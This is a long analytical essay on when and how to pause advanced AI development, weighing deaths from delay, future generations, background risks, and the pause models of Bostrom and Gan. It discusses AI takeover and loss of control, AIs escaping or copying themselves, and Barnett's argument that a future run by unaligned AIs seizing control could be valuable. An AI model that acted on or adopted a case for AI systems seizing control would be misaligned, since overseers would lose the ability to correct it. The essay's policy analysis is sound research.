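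None of this shows that K is large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. If a broad ban cost the United States 1 percent of GDP every year for ten years, the total would be less than $10,000 per person, so the ban would be worth its cost if it lowered each person's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. The ten-year moratorium in the example lowers the risk by 7.6 points, before counting the deaths during the delay. If the ban cost 10 percent of GDP a year, a skeptic who expected it to lower the risk by less than 0.8 points would have good reason to oppose it.

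The reassurance is therefore nearly right for a narrow ban and wrong for a broad one. If advanced AI is fifteen years away, a ten-year narrow ban does little harm unless it becomes permanent or discredits later pauses. In the same scenario, a ten-year broad ban does harm for all ten years and brings no benefit. It could even make any later delay more harmful, because the weaker systems it forbids might have helped researchers find ways to keep people alive while they wait.

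## How does the answer change if future generations count?

The deaths that count against delay are those of people already alive. On an impersonal view, people who may exist later count as much, including those whose existence depends on what we do now. There could be so many of them that a delay of a few decades hardly changes the expected total, while a slightly lower risk of extinction raises it greatly.

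Bostrom did not count future generations in his 2026 model and left that view for future work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the omission very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier papers helped to found the study of the far future. Häggström also says that he cares about future generations, a preference the model ignores even though he is alive today.

### One percentage point or ten million years

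The best-known argument for the impersonal view is Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilization could run 10⁴² computer operations per second around each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. That allows 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in all. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Even with only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

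This looks like an argument for the greatest possible haste. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny share of what they could support. If a good future lasts a billion years, each year of delay costs a billionth of its value, while one percentage point less existential risk adds a hundredth. A one-point reduction is therefore worth

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years of delay

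Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed. If the risk from advanced AI is 20 percent and the death rate stays at today's level, another year of delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.5 percentage points. On the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, a reduction of 0.00000008 percentage points is enough.

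The same 2003 paper says that people who care only about those already alive should give more weight to speed, because those already alive need advanced medicine to arrive within their lifetimes. His 2026 model develops this point.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that well-being adds up across people, and that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. Dropping the last assumption changes the result most. If the future loses 3 percent of its value for each year it starts later, a larger future no longer strengthens the case for waiting, because the discount takes the same proportion of its value. At a risk of 20 percent, another year of delay would then have to lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Discounting favors an earlier launch here because nearly all the value comes afterward, whereas it favored delay in Bostrom's model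 of people alive today. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods.

### Superintelligence in 2034 or in 2100

One advocate of pausing has used similar reasoning to make a calculation in dollars, in reply to the objection that a pause ignores the benefits of AI. The calculation compares superintelligence by 2034 with superintelligence by 2100, and assigns a value of zero to a future in which AI never surpasses humans.

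| | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes well | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes well | $10²⁶ | $10²⁶ − $10²⁴ |
| Value if it goes badly | −$10¹⁸ | −$10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | $5 × 10²⁵ | about $7 × 10²⁵ |

The $10²⁶ is about a trillion times the world's current yearly output. The $10¹⁸ stands for a trillion lost lives at a million dollars each, and the $10²⁴ stands for the people who would die or suffer during the extra 66 years.

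Delaying AI from 2034 to 2100 raises expected value by about 40 percent, almost entirely because the chance of success is assumed to rise from 50 to 70 percent. The loss if AI goes badly is too small to affect the result, and waiting 66 years reduces the value of success by only 1 percent. If the chance of success were 50 percent at both dates, expected value would be about 1 percent higher with AI in 2034, so delay is better only if the chance in 2100 exceeds 50.5 percent.

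The twenty points are a premise of the case for pausing, not a finding. Spread over 66 years, they come to 0.3 points a year, less than a third of the rate McAleese guessed. That makes the assumption fairly modest, but it gives a skeptic no evidence that a pause would make AI safer, because it takes that for granted.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else destroys civilization before 2100. The author doubts that including other disasters would change the conclusion. This is probably right if waiting raises the chance of success by twenty points, since the chance of such a disaster would have to exceed 28 percent to cancel that gain. The conclusion is less secure if the gain is smaller. If other dangers add up to 8 percent a century, waiting until 2100 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 3.4 points, instead of half a point.

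### The danger from everything else

McAleese based his 8 percent estimate for technologies other than AI on figures in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. The risks that build up steadily are far smaller. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per century, and all natural disasters together carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. If these were the only risks besides AI, McAleese thinks the world could wait a thousand years without much added danger. At his rate, the wait would add about 3 percentage points of risk.

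The other technologies give a stronger reason for haste. Safe superintelligence could help people handle engineered pandemics and later dangers if it came first. Developing it last would mean that humanity had to survive all of those dangers without its help, and then the launch of AI as well. McAleese replies that building AI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow both AI and the other dangerous technologies. But he doesn't recommend waiting for centuries, because he expects that another year of safety research would eventually remove less risk than the other technologies add in that year.

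A model by Damon Binder from 2021, which Bostrom cites among earlier work on the impersonal view, gives an exact rule for when that point comes. Let h(t) be the yearly rate of extinction from causes other than AI. Let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t goes well, so that p(t) = 1 − R(t). In the model, a successful launch secures the future and ends all other dangers, while a failed one means extinction. The aim is to maximize the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by p(t). Waiting raises that chance as long as

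p′(t) / p(t) > h(t)

where p′(t) is the rate at which p is rising. In other words, waiting pays while safety improves proportionally faster than the background hazard, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal. If research stalled and later sped up again, it could still be worth waiting through the stall.

Suppose a launch would go well with probability 80 percent today and 81 percent next year. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of extinction from other causes during the year is below about 1.2 percent, since 0.81 × (1 − 0.012) is roughly 0.80.

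Binder's rule can also be written as

yearly fall in risk > h × (1 − R)

This rule is nearly the same as the stopping rule for people alive today, except that it uses humanity's chance of extinction instead of a person's chance of dying. About 0.76 percent of people die each year, but McAleese's figures imply a yearly chance of extinction or similar catastrophe of only about 0.09 percent. The table applies the rule to the illustrative risk curve, which starts at 40 percent.

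| Yearly background hazard | Risk from AI at the best launch date | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (steady risks only) | 0.03% | 72 |
| 0.09% (with other technologies) | 0.9% | 38 |
| 1% | 9% | 15 |

On the same curve, the best date for advanced AI to arrive, for people alive today, is about 7 years away with Bostrom's death rate, or 18 with the current one. If future generations count and risk falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, it would be worth waiting almost fifty years, until hardly any risk was left, because the yearly fall needed to justify waiting never exceeds 0.09 points.

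The last row also describes a government that fears for its own survival. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it might launch AI at a risk of 9 percent, long before the best date for humanity. Binder points out that a new safety technique could therefore increase the total danger if it made AI just safe enough for such a government to launch.

The background hazard is the least well-supported number in this estimate, and a pause could change it. If the danger at any moment depends only on which technologies exist, slowing down makes long-run survival less likely, because the world goes through the same dangerous stages and spends longer in each. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) analyzes this case separately from transition risk, which comes from the move to a new technology. The launch of advanced AI is mainly a transition risk,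 which preparation can reduce. Engineered pandemics may remain a threat for as long as the tools to make them are ahead of the defenses.

An early essay, *Differential technological development*, applied a simple model to answers from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. It found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme dangers. Opinions from 2008 are poor evidence about today's hazards, but the result shows that someone can care a great deal about the far future and still favor speeding up AI.

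Both McAleese and Binder assume that safe AI would end the other dangers. This matters because, as the summary *High Risk, Low Reward* explains, humanity probably won't last long enough to have an enormous future if high risk continues century after century. If the risk stays at 0.2 percent a year, the expected future is only 500 years long, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about five years of delay instead of ten million. Bostrom's exchange rate therefore depends on the present period of danger coming to an end.

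### Would a future run by AIs be worthless?

The calculations so far treat every future as either good or worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources between them. A pause could then do harm by changing who has power, even if it made extinction less likely. For example, a delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 20 to 15 percent but made the surviving future 6 percent less valuable would gain nothing.

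Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, raises a more basic objection, that human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI are very different outcomes. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes one prevailing approach as treating both as futures of roughly zero value. Barnett argues that an asteroid that killed everyone could leave an empty universe, but AIs that replaced humanity would probably build a civilization of their own. A utilitarian who is impartial between species has to ask how much well-being that civilization would contain.

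Barnett thinks a future shaped by unaligned AIs could contain a great deal of value. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may arise easily in complex minds. AIs that learn from human data would probably also pick up human moral concepts. Humans are not very utilitarian themselves. Few want to fill the universe with happy beings, and many would rather preserve nature than use it for that purpose. He concludes that, from a utilitarian standpoint, working to align AI with human preferences, and delaying AI to allow for that work, could be good, bad or roughly neutral.

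Barnett thinks the usual case for a long delay relies on valuing the survival of the human species for its own sake. Someone who holds that value would postpone a cure for aging by a century, letting billions of people die, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this as favoritism toward a species. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but for their sake he would weigh the risk against the medical benefits of AI, and he suspects that delay does more harm than good if the risk is below about one in three. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values.

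Greenblatt replied that Barnett pays too much attention to consciousness that arises as a by-product of economic activity. He expects most future value to come from deliberate attempts to create good lives. Two agents who both wanted good experiences could still disagree about which ones are best, and with the same computing power, one might produce only a hundredth as much value by the other's standards. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to end up with values closer to his own than AIs that had seized power would.

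Another commenter, Rohin, supported this with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including his. An AI aligned with humanity would give his values a weight of 1 in 1,000, while an AI with randomly drawn values would give them an expected weight of 1 in 1,000,000. Barnett answered that values also change as human generations replace one another, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Rohin said he still has much more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

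The toy model can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that an AI's values are no more likely than chance to match ours, which Barnett denies. But his objection needs a strong premise to defeat the impersonal case for delay. In the calculation for 2034 and 2100, delay still has the higher expected value unless a future run by unaligned AIs is worth more than 95 percent as much as one that goes well. With a background risk of 8 percent a century, the threshold drops to about 71 percent. Barnett thinks that a future run by unaligned AIs could be worth nearly as much as one that goes well, or even more, so he can accept this arithmetic without giving up his objection. But someone who thinks only that AI lives would have considerable value should still favor the delay.

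Uncertainty about v is also a reason to wait. As Greenblatt notes, people who keep control can later create AIs with values they endorse. If AIs seize control first and their values turn out to be worthless, nobody can reverse the takeover.

### What remains of the late scenarios

If future people count fully and a takeover would destroy most of the future's value, the value of a moratorium is almost equal to the risk it removes. The table uses the ten-year moratorium from the running example, with a background hazard of 0.09 percent a year. The dates, probabilities and risk curve are illustrative.

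| No-pause arrival date | Probability | AI risk avoided (points) | Lost to background risk (points) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 17.4 |
| 6 years | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected | | 7.6 | 0.3 | 7.3 |

Waiting cancels only about 4 percent of the benefit. In the 6-year scenario, using Bostrom's death rate, the moratorium shortened the lives of people now alive, but it is clearly worthwhile when future generations count. The 15-year scenario adds neither benefit nor cost. Even if a broad ban made people poorer for ten years, that harm would be small compared with the value of a billion-year future, unless the ban did lasting damage.

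A ten-year freeze would matter even in the 15-year scenario. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, it would shorten the lives of people now alive, but on the impersonal view, which counts future generations, it would raise the chance of a good future by almost 5 percentage points.

A ban that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity might lose most of its potential without advanced AI. If the ten-year moratorium has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban would forfeit the whole long-term future, the expected gain drops from 7.3 points to about 3. The gain disappears if that chance is above roughly 8 percent. The same loss occurs in the 15-year scenario, where the moratorium has no benefit to offset it. Someone who expects advanced AI to come late and cares about future generations therefore has little reason to worry about a ban's ordinary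 drawbacks, but good reason to insist on a way to end it.

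## Should a pause start now or wait until advanced AI is nearer?

Even if a ban can be ended reliably, a government must still decide when to start it. If there is enough political will for only one pause, starting today could use it up while advanced AI is still fifteen years away, but waiting could mean acting too late.

In the illustrative example, where advanced AI arrives in 2, 6 or 15 years with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a ten-year ban that starts now and lets preparation continue gains 3.6 years on average. If the same ban began just before advanced AI arrived, it would gain ten years in every scenario, provided that somebody noticed in time. If q is the chance of noticing, the triggered pause gains more when

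10 × q > 3.6

which means when q is above 36 percent.

For other forecasts, the threshold is the average value of F(t) over the length of the ban. For a ten-year ban, it is about 20 percent using Ord's distribution and 45 percent using Kokotajlo's from early 2026. If advanced AI has a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, the threshold is at least 62 percent. People who expect AI soon therefore have the least reason to wait for a trigger. The case for waiting is stronger for short pauses, because a two-year ban that started today would gain nothing in the illustrative example. This reason to wait doesn't apply to a freeze, because starting a freeze early doesn't shorten the delay.

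Measuring the bans by risk avoided instead of years of delay also raises the threshold. On the illustrative risk curve, which starts at 40 percent and falls by about a tenth of its value each year, the immediate ban avoids 7.6 percentage points of expected risk. A triggered ban that always worked would avoid 12.6 points, so the chance of noticing has to be above 60 percent for the triggered ban to do better, up from 36 percent when counting years. The threshold is higher because much of the triggered ban's extra delay comes in the 15-year scenario, where the risk has already dropped below 9 percent and another year reduces it only slightly.

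This comparison assumes that a year of safety research reduces risk by the same proportion no matter how advanced the systems researchers can study are. If researchers learn much faster from more advanced systems, a late pause is worth more.

### Build quickly, then wait

Bostrom calls the time until AGI is ready Phase 1 and any deliberate wait before its launch Phase 2. During Phase 1, safety researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with. During Phase 2, they can run the finished AGI in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and use its abilities for safety research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first in Phase 2, which he calls a "safety windfall", then a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

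In most of his scenarios, safety work in Phase 2 reduces risk by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 therefore remove 48 percent of the risk, compared with 23 percent for five years of Phase 1 at 5 percent a year.

The table shows how long Bostrom finds it best to wait once AGI is ready, assuming safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year in both Phase 1 and the five-year part of Phase 2. The starting risk is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.

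| Years until AGI is ready | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The best pause is shorter when AGI comes later, because researchers will have removed more of the risk by then. Most of the best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows. The finding that pauses should be short therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the windfall of fast safety progress is short.

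It also depends on his death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which is about three times today's. If AGI were ready today with a 50 percent risk, and people cared only about years of life, the best pause would be 1.3 years at his death rate but 6.3 years at today's. With a 20 percent risk, it would be 1.3 years at either rate.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well, and in many cases it becomes best to build AGI sooner than companies otherwise would. If AGI would be ready in ten years and the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, which is 8.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the best launch date is 7.2 years from now, whether AGI would otherwise have been ready in 5, 10 or 20 years. He advises building AGI quickly, then taking time before launching it.

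The case for haste is less secure than the case for a late pause. At a starting risk of 50 percent, launching in 1.3 years carries a 26 percent chance that everyone dies. Taking ten years to build AGI and then waiting 1.3 years lowers that chance to 16 percent. Counting only years of life, and using Bostrom's death rate, the early launch gives people alive today an average of about 1,000 more years, compared with 900 for the late one. At today's death rate, the late launch gives more, about 1,095 years compared with 1,025. Bostrom also doubts that anyone can much change how long it takes to build AGI, and he doesn't count the harm that a deliberate rush might do by intensifying competition.

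A late pause also lets developers test the system they mean to launch. In Bostrom's testing model, a new AGI's risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Developers run the first test about two months into Phase 2, when safety work has cut the risk by a fifth and the average has fallen to 40 percent. The chance of failing the test equals the system's true risk at that moment. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

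A company that is ahead could pause at this stage without any new law by using up its lead over competitors. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. That might be enough for the shortest pauses in the table, while a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement among competitors or governments.

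### When the danger begins before launch

In Bostrom's main model, AI kills people only if a launch goes wrong, so a finished system can stay in a laboratory for years without doing harm. He also considers that systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. If the death rate doubled during Phase 2, the best pause would drop from 9.4 months to 3.6 months for AGI that is five years away and has a 20 percent starting risk.

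Gan goes further and treats every stage of development as dangerous. His model covers the 18 months it would take, at full speed, to get from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI. Month 0 is when the Automated Coder arrives, which may be some way off.

Gan applies Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks to AI development itself. State hazard comes from existing models and builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard but leaves total step hazard the same, unless people use the time to make the models safer.

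They do this by building up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which protects against every later model as well as the current one. At any moment,

monthly hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and the pace is how much capability increases in a month. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. At full speed a company spends 50 percent of its computing power on making AI more capable, 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety. A month of safety research at that level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

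The monthly hazard climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the 18 months. It totals 1.386, with three quarters of that in the last three months. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so the full-speed path has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control.

We can now ask what a month's pause achieves. It adds knowledge, which protects against all the hazard still ahead, but the current model remains dangerous while everyone waits. The net saving is

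value of a month = m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At month 0 this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Pausing for that one month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent, and pausing for twelve would lower it to 40 percent.

A month of pause is worth less the later it comes, because less hazard remains to prevent and the model available by then is more dangerous. After month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good. This cutoff depends slightly on what companies do during the pause. If they move their capability researchers' computing power to safety, a month of pause at the start is worth 0.255 and pausing helps until month 16.7. If they give all their computing power to customers instead, pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

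In Gan's safest plan, the company stops improving its AI as soon as the Automated Coder arrives, and spends all its computing power on safety for a year. It then resumes development, following its original schedule one year late. Because its computing power has kept growing, this takes only an eighth of the total. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until month 30. The plan leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and 8 percent if it is only 0.69 times as productive.

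The plan meets two limits. The hazard never exceeds about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no milestone arrives more than a year late, which is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the hazard limit. Reducing it enough would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months the company has, even if all computing power went to safety. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, he doesn't know whether one could.

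### How much of this is judgement?

The hazards and the productivity of safety research in this model are assumed, not measured. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year that a rival would need. In the same example, the project guesses that the chance of catastrophe would fall to 40 percent if outside assessors judged each company's risk and governments capped it. Gan derives the 8.3 percent monthly benefit of safety research by assuming that this policy works like a twelve-month pause at the start. The equal split between state and step hazard and the division of computing power are illustrative.

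The model therefore isn't evidence that a pause would work, because its estimate of what safety research achieves comes from a guess that a similar policy would work. If safety research achieved nothing, stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting capability research would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, since people would be exposed to each dangerous AI system for longer.

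The model is more informative about timing. Gan tests whether it would be better to start a twelve-month pause later, when stronger AI models might make safety research more productive. He also considers that knowledge from early AI models might be less useful for later ones. In each case the risk without a pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best month |
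|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to start a pause helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses its value. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, so a government that started too early would lose little.

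Starting too late could be much worse. Suppose, in the last case in the table, that regulators also forbid the total hazard from ever exceeding 0.15 a month. The twelve-month pause then has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. If the pause started earlier, researchers wouldn't learn enough to protect against the final models, and if it started later, the hazard would already have passed the limit.

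The best time to start a pause could be later if development were slower. Gan reruns the model with 36 months between the two milestones instead of 18. If half of early knowledge loses its value and productivity stays the same, the best starting point moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, although waiting until then lowers the risk by only about 1 point.

### Why the models disagree

Under both models, a pause should start late in AI development. Bostrom would wait until AGI is ready, and Gan until AI has taken over software engineering. If advanced AI is fifteen years away, neither model supports a ban that starts today. But if the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, Gan's starting point could be only months away, and it would make little difference whether governments paused now or waited.

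The models differ on the period between those two points. Bostrom would move through it quickly, while Gan would pause at its start, mainly because they assume the danger occurs at different times. Bostrom assumes it all comes at launch, so a month of safety research protects against all of it, whether the research is done before or after AGI is ready. The best time to pause is then when research is fastest. Gan assumes much of the danger comes during development, so a month of research protects against less of it if done later.

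Gan's and Bostrom's scenarios differ most at the end of development. In Gan's, keeping the finished system for one month, even with no further development, would carry about a 45 percent risk of catastrophe. No safety windfall could justify that risk, because Gan counts no danger after the system is complete, so the new knowledge would have nothing to prevent. In Bostrom's, the system is harmless during that month, and all the danger is still to come.

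Both assumptions are extreme. A powerful system could escape or be stolen before launch, or cause a catastrophe long afterward. The choice between the two models depends mostly on whether developers can keep a finished system secure while they study it. If they can, it makes sense to pause late and learn from the real system. Otherwise, they should stop while their systems are still weak enough to control, even if research on those systems is slower.

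### The case for a conditional pause

A conditional pause is set out in rules in advance and takes effect only when a specified trigger is met. One version from the 2023 debate would test whether an AI can copy itself and keep running without human help. If the AI could do, say, 80 percent of the necessary tasks with 80 percent reliability, its developer would have to stop until the developer could show that the system was safe.

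Supporters of waiting argue that researchers would have better models to study during the pause, and that people would already have seen how AI causes harm in practice. They also expect wider agreement, because few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, and a conditional rule doesn't require companies to give up anything they are doing today. As the evidence of danger becomes clearer, the public may accept a longer pause than it would now.

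The trigger for a later pause might fail. Companies could design their systems to stay just below the threshold, or a test might miss a dangerous ability. One solution is to set the threshold low enough to leave a wide margin, which gives up little of the delay if the pause is long. In the illustrative example, a ten-year ban that starts eighteen months before advanced AI still gains 8.5 years. For it to beat an immediate ban, the chance of noticing that advanced AI is near must be above 42 percent, compared with 36 percent with no margin. The same margin would use up three quarters of a two-year ban.

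A conditional pause is also much less appealing if better models don't help safety research as much as Bostrom expects. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, points out that AI tends to improve fastest at tasks where success is easy to measure, and success is easier to measure in capabilities research than in safety research. A model good enough to speed up safety research could therefore speed up capabilities research even more, unless the rules of the pause prevented it.

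### The case for pausing as soon as possible

Some supporters of conditional commitments would still prefer an immediate pause. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and thought adequate protection could not be ready in time. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a partial pause, which governments are more likely to adopt.

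Dickens argues that a pause would be harder to achieve once AI reaches human level, by which he means that it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such AI would be enormously profitable, so companies would lobby harder against a pause. If one person with a good model could do research that once took a team of experts, secret projects would also be harder to detect. And if AI had transformed the economy, a plan made years earlier might no longer work.

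He also doubts that a leading company would stop voluntarily at the last moment. It would definitely lose profit by stopping, to avoid a catastrophe that might never happen or that a less careful competitor might cause anyway. He doubts that its leaders could assess the risk rationally under that pressure. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's late pause if it depends on companies stopping voluntarily, but less so if governments have already agreed to enforce it.

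Public opinion could make a pause easier to achieve later. Dickens thinks that if AI starts taking people's jobs, public anger might outweigh the money to be made from continuing to develop it. He hopes it will, but doesn't think this is a reason to wait.

Another argument for haste is that governments can't stop AI at a moment's notice, because treaties often take years to negotiate and laws take months or years to come into force. But an immediate pause would face the same delays. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that negotiators need three years to agree on any ban. A ten-year ban that takes effect as soon as they finish comes too late for the 2-year scenario, and avoids 3.3 points of expected risk instead of 7.6. A triggered ban that is ready by the same date could avoid up to 6.4 points, and would do better than the immediate one if it had more than a 52 percent chance of working.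 If the negotiators didn't start until the trigger went off, they would need three years' warning. Because treaties are slow, there is a strong reason to begin negotiating now, but not necessarily to stop AI development as soon as a treaty is signed.

All these comparisons assume that the world gets only one pause. Many supporters of an immediate pause disagree. They argue that a first pause would make later ones easier, because governments would have inspectors, agreements and experience, and people who now think that nobody can stop AI would have seen it happen. Others worry that a pause with no visible benefit would discredit the idea. Some people think that a pause soon after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also considers a 2023 pause premature. But according to Gan, Amodei also argues that safety research achieves far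 more with today's models than it did a few years ago. A pause now might therefore bring more visible benefits than one in 2023 would have.

We can work out how much damage a first pause would have to do to later ones before it became a mistake. Let q be the chance that a later, triggered pause succeeds if there is no pause now, and q′ the chance that it succeeds after a first one. If both pauses last ten years and let preparation continue, pausing now gains more time on the illustrative numbers when

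3.6 + 10 × q′ > 10 × q

So the first pause is worthwhile, leaving aside its other downsides, unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than 36 percentage points. If the first pause used up all the political will, q′ would be zero, which gives the original threshold of 36 percent. If the chance of a later pause would otherwise have been 70 percent, it could drop to 34 percent before pausing now lost time overall. On the illustrative risk curve, it could drop to 16 percent before pausing now increased the expected risk, because the first pause gains most of its time in the early scenarios, where the danger is greatest.

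Nobody knows how a first AI pause would affect q′. People who disagree about this sometimes cite the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave governments experience in developing vaccines quickly but also left them facing more organized opposition to emergency measures. An AI pause would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown did, so it might provoke less opposition. But its benefits would be harder to see, because if it worked, nobody would experience the catastrophe it prevented.

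## What if some development continues, or progress catches up when the pause ends?

Whenever a pause starts, some work toward advanced AI will probably continue. The carry-over share, the part of ordinary progress that survives a pause, depends on whether factories keep producing AI chips, whether researchers keep improving algorithms, how much work continues in secret, and what countries outside the agreement do. None of the usual rules for a pause would stop all of this activity.

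| Rule | Chip production | Algorithmic research | Secret work | Countries outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Continues | Continues on smaller models | Hard to hide while it needs big data centers | Continue |
| Cap on computing power | Continues unless demand falls | Slows if the cap is very low | Depends on how many chips inspectors miss | Continue, perhaps with fewer chips |
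| Ban on AI research | Continues | Stops wherever governments can enforce the ban | Easy for a small team to hide | Continue |

A ban on large training runs would let more work continue than other kinds of pause. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, so they would have a reason to buy more chips. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Even then, the group expects engineers to keep finding cheaper ways to run models, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

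A cap on computing power can limit the number of operations in a training run or the number of chips an organization may use. Both kinds of cap still allow small experiments, so their effect on algorithmic progress depends on how much computing power researchers need to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this progress dramatically. They might begin to slow it if set at one-tenth to one-hundredth of the computing power developers used to train leading models in 2025.

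*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches the opposite conclusion because its model assumes that finding better algorithms requires computing power for experiments. With the slower spending growth that OpenAI itself forecast, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The truth may be between these two views, because researchers can find a promising idea in a small experiment but may need a large one to learn whether it works in a leading model.

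Chip supply responds slowly to any of these rules. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a very large data center typically takes two to five years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. During a one-year pause, builders would therefore keep finishing projects they had already begun. A five-year pause would give investors time to cancel projects, and replacing the lost capacity afterward would take years, so the carry-over share could be lower for a long pause than for a short one.

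### Would stored-up chips cause a sudden jump?

A hardware overhang is computing power that companies could use to build much stronger AI but haven't yet. If the total power of the world's AI chips doubled every six months during a five-year ban, companies would have about 1,000 times as much computing power when the ban ended, or about 100 times as much if it doubled every nine months. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in ability, so she thinks a pause that makes these jumps more likely is probably harmful.

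In Gan's model, going from automated software engineering to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months without a pause. The formula in Gan's paper on risk ceilings implies that a company that pauses for a year at the start, while its chips accumulate, would then need only about 11 months. After a three-year pause, it would need less than four. The carry-over share, meaning the fraction of the pause offset by faster progress afterward, is about 0.56 for the one-year pause and 0.40 for the three-year pause. The longer pause therefore still gains more time overall, but it leaves governments much less time to react during the final stage.

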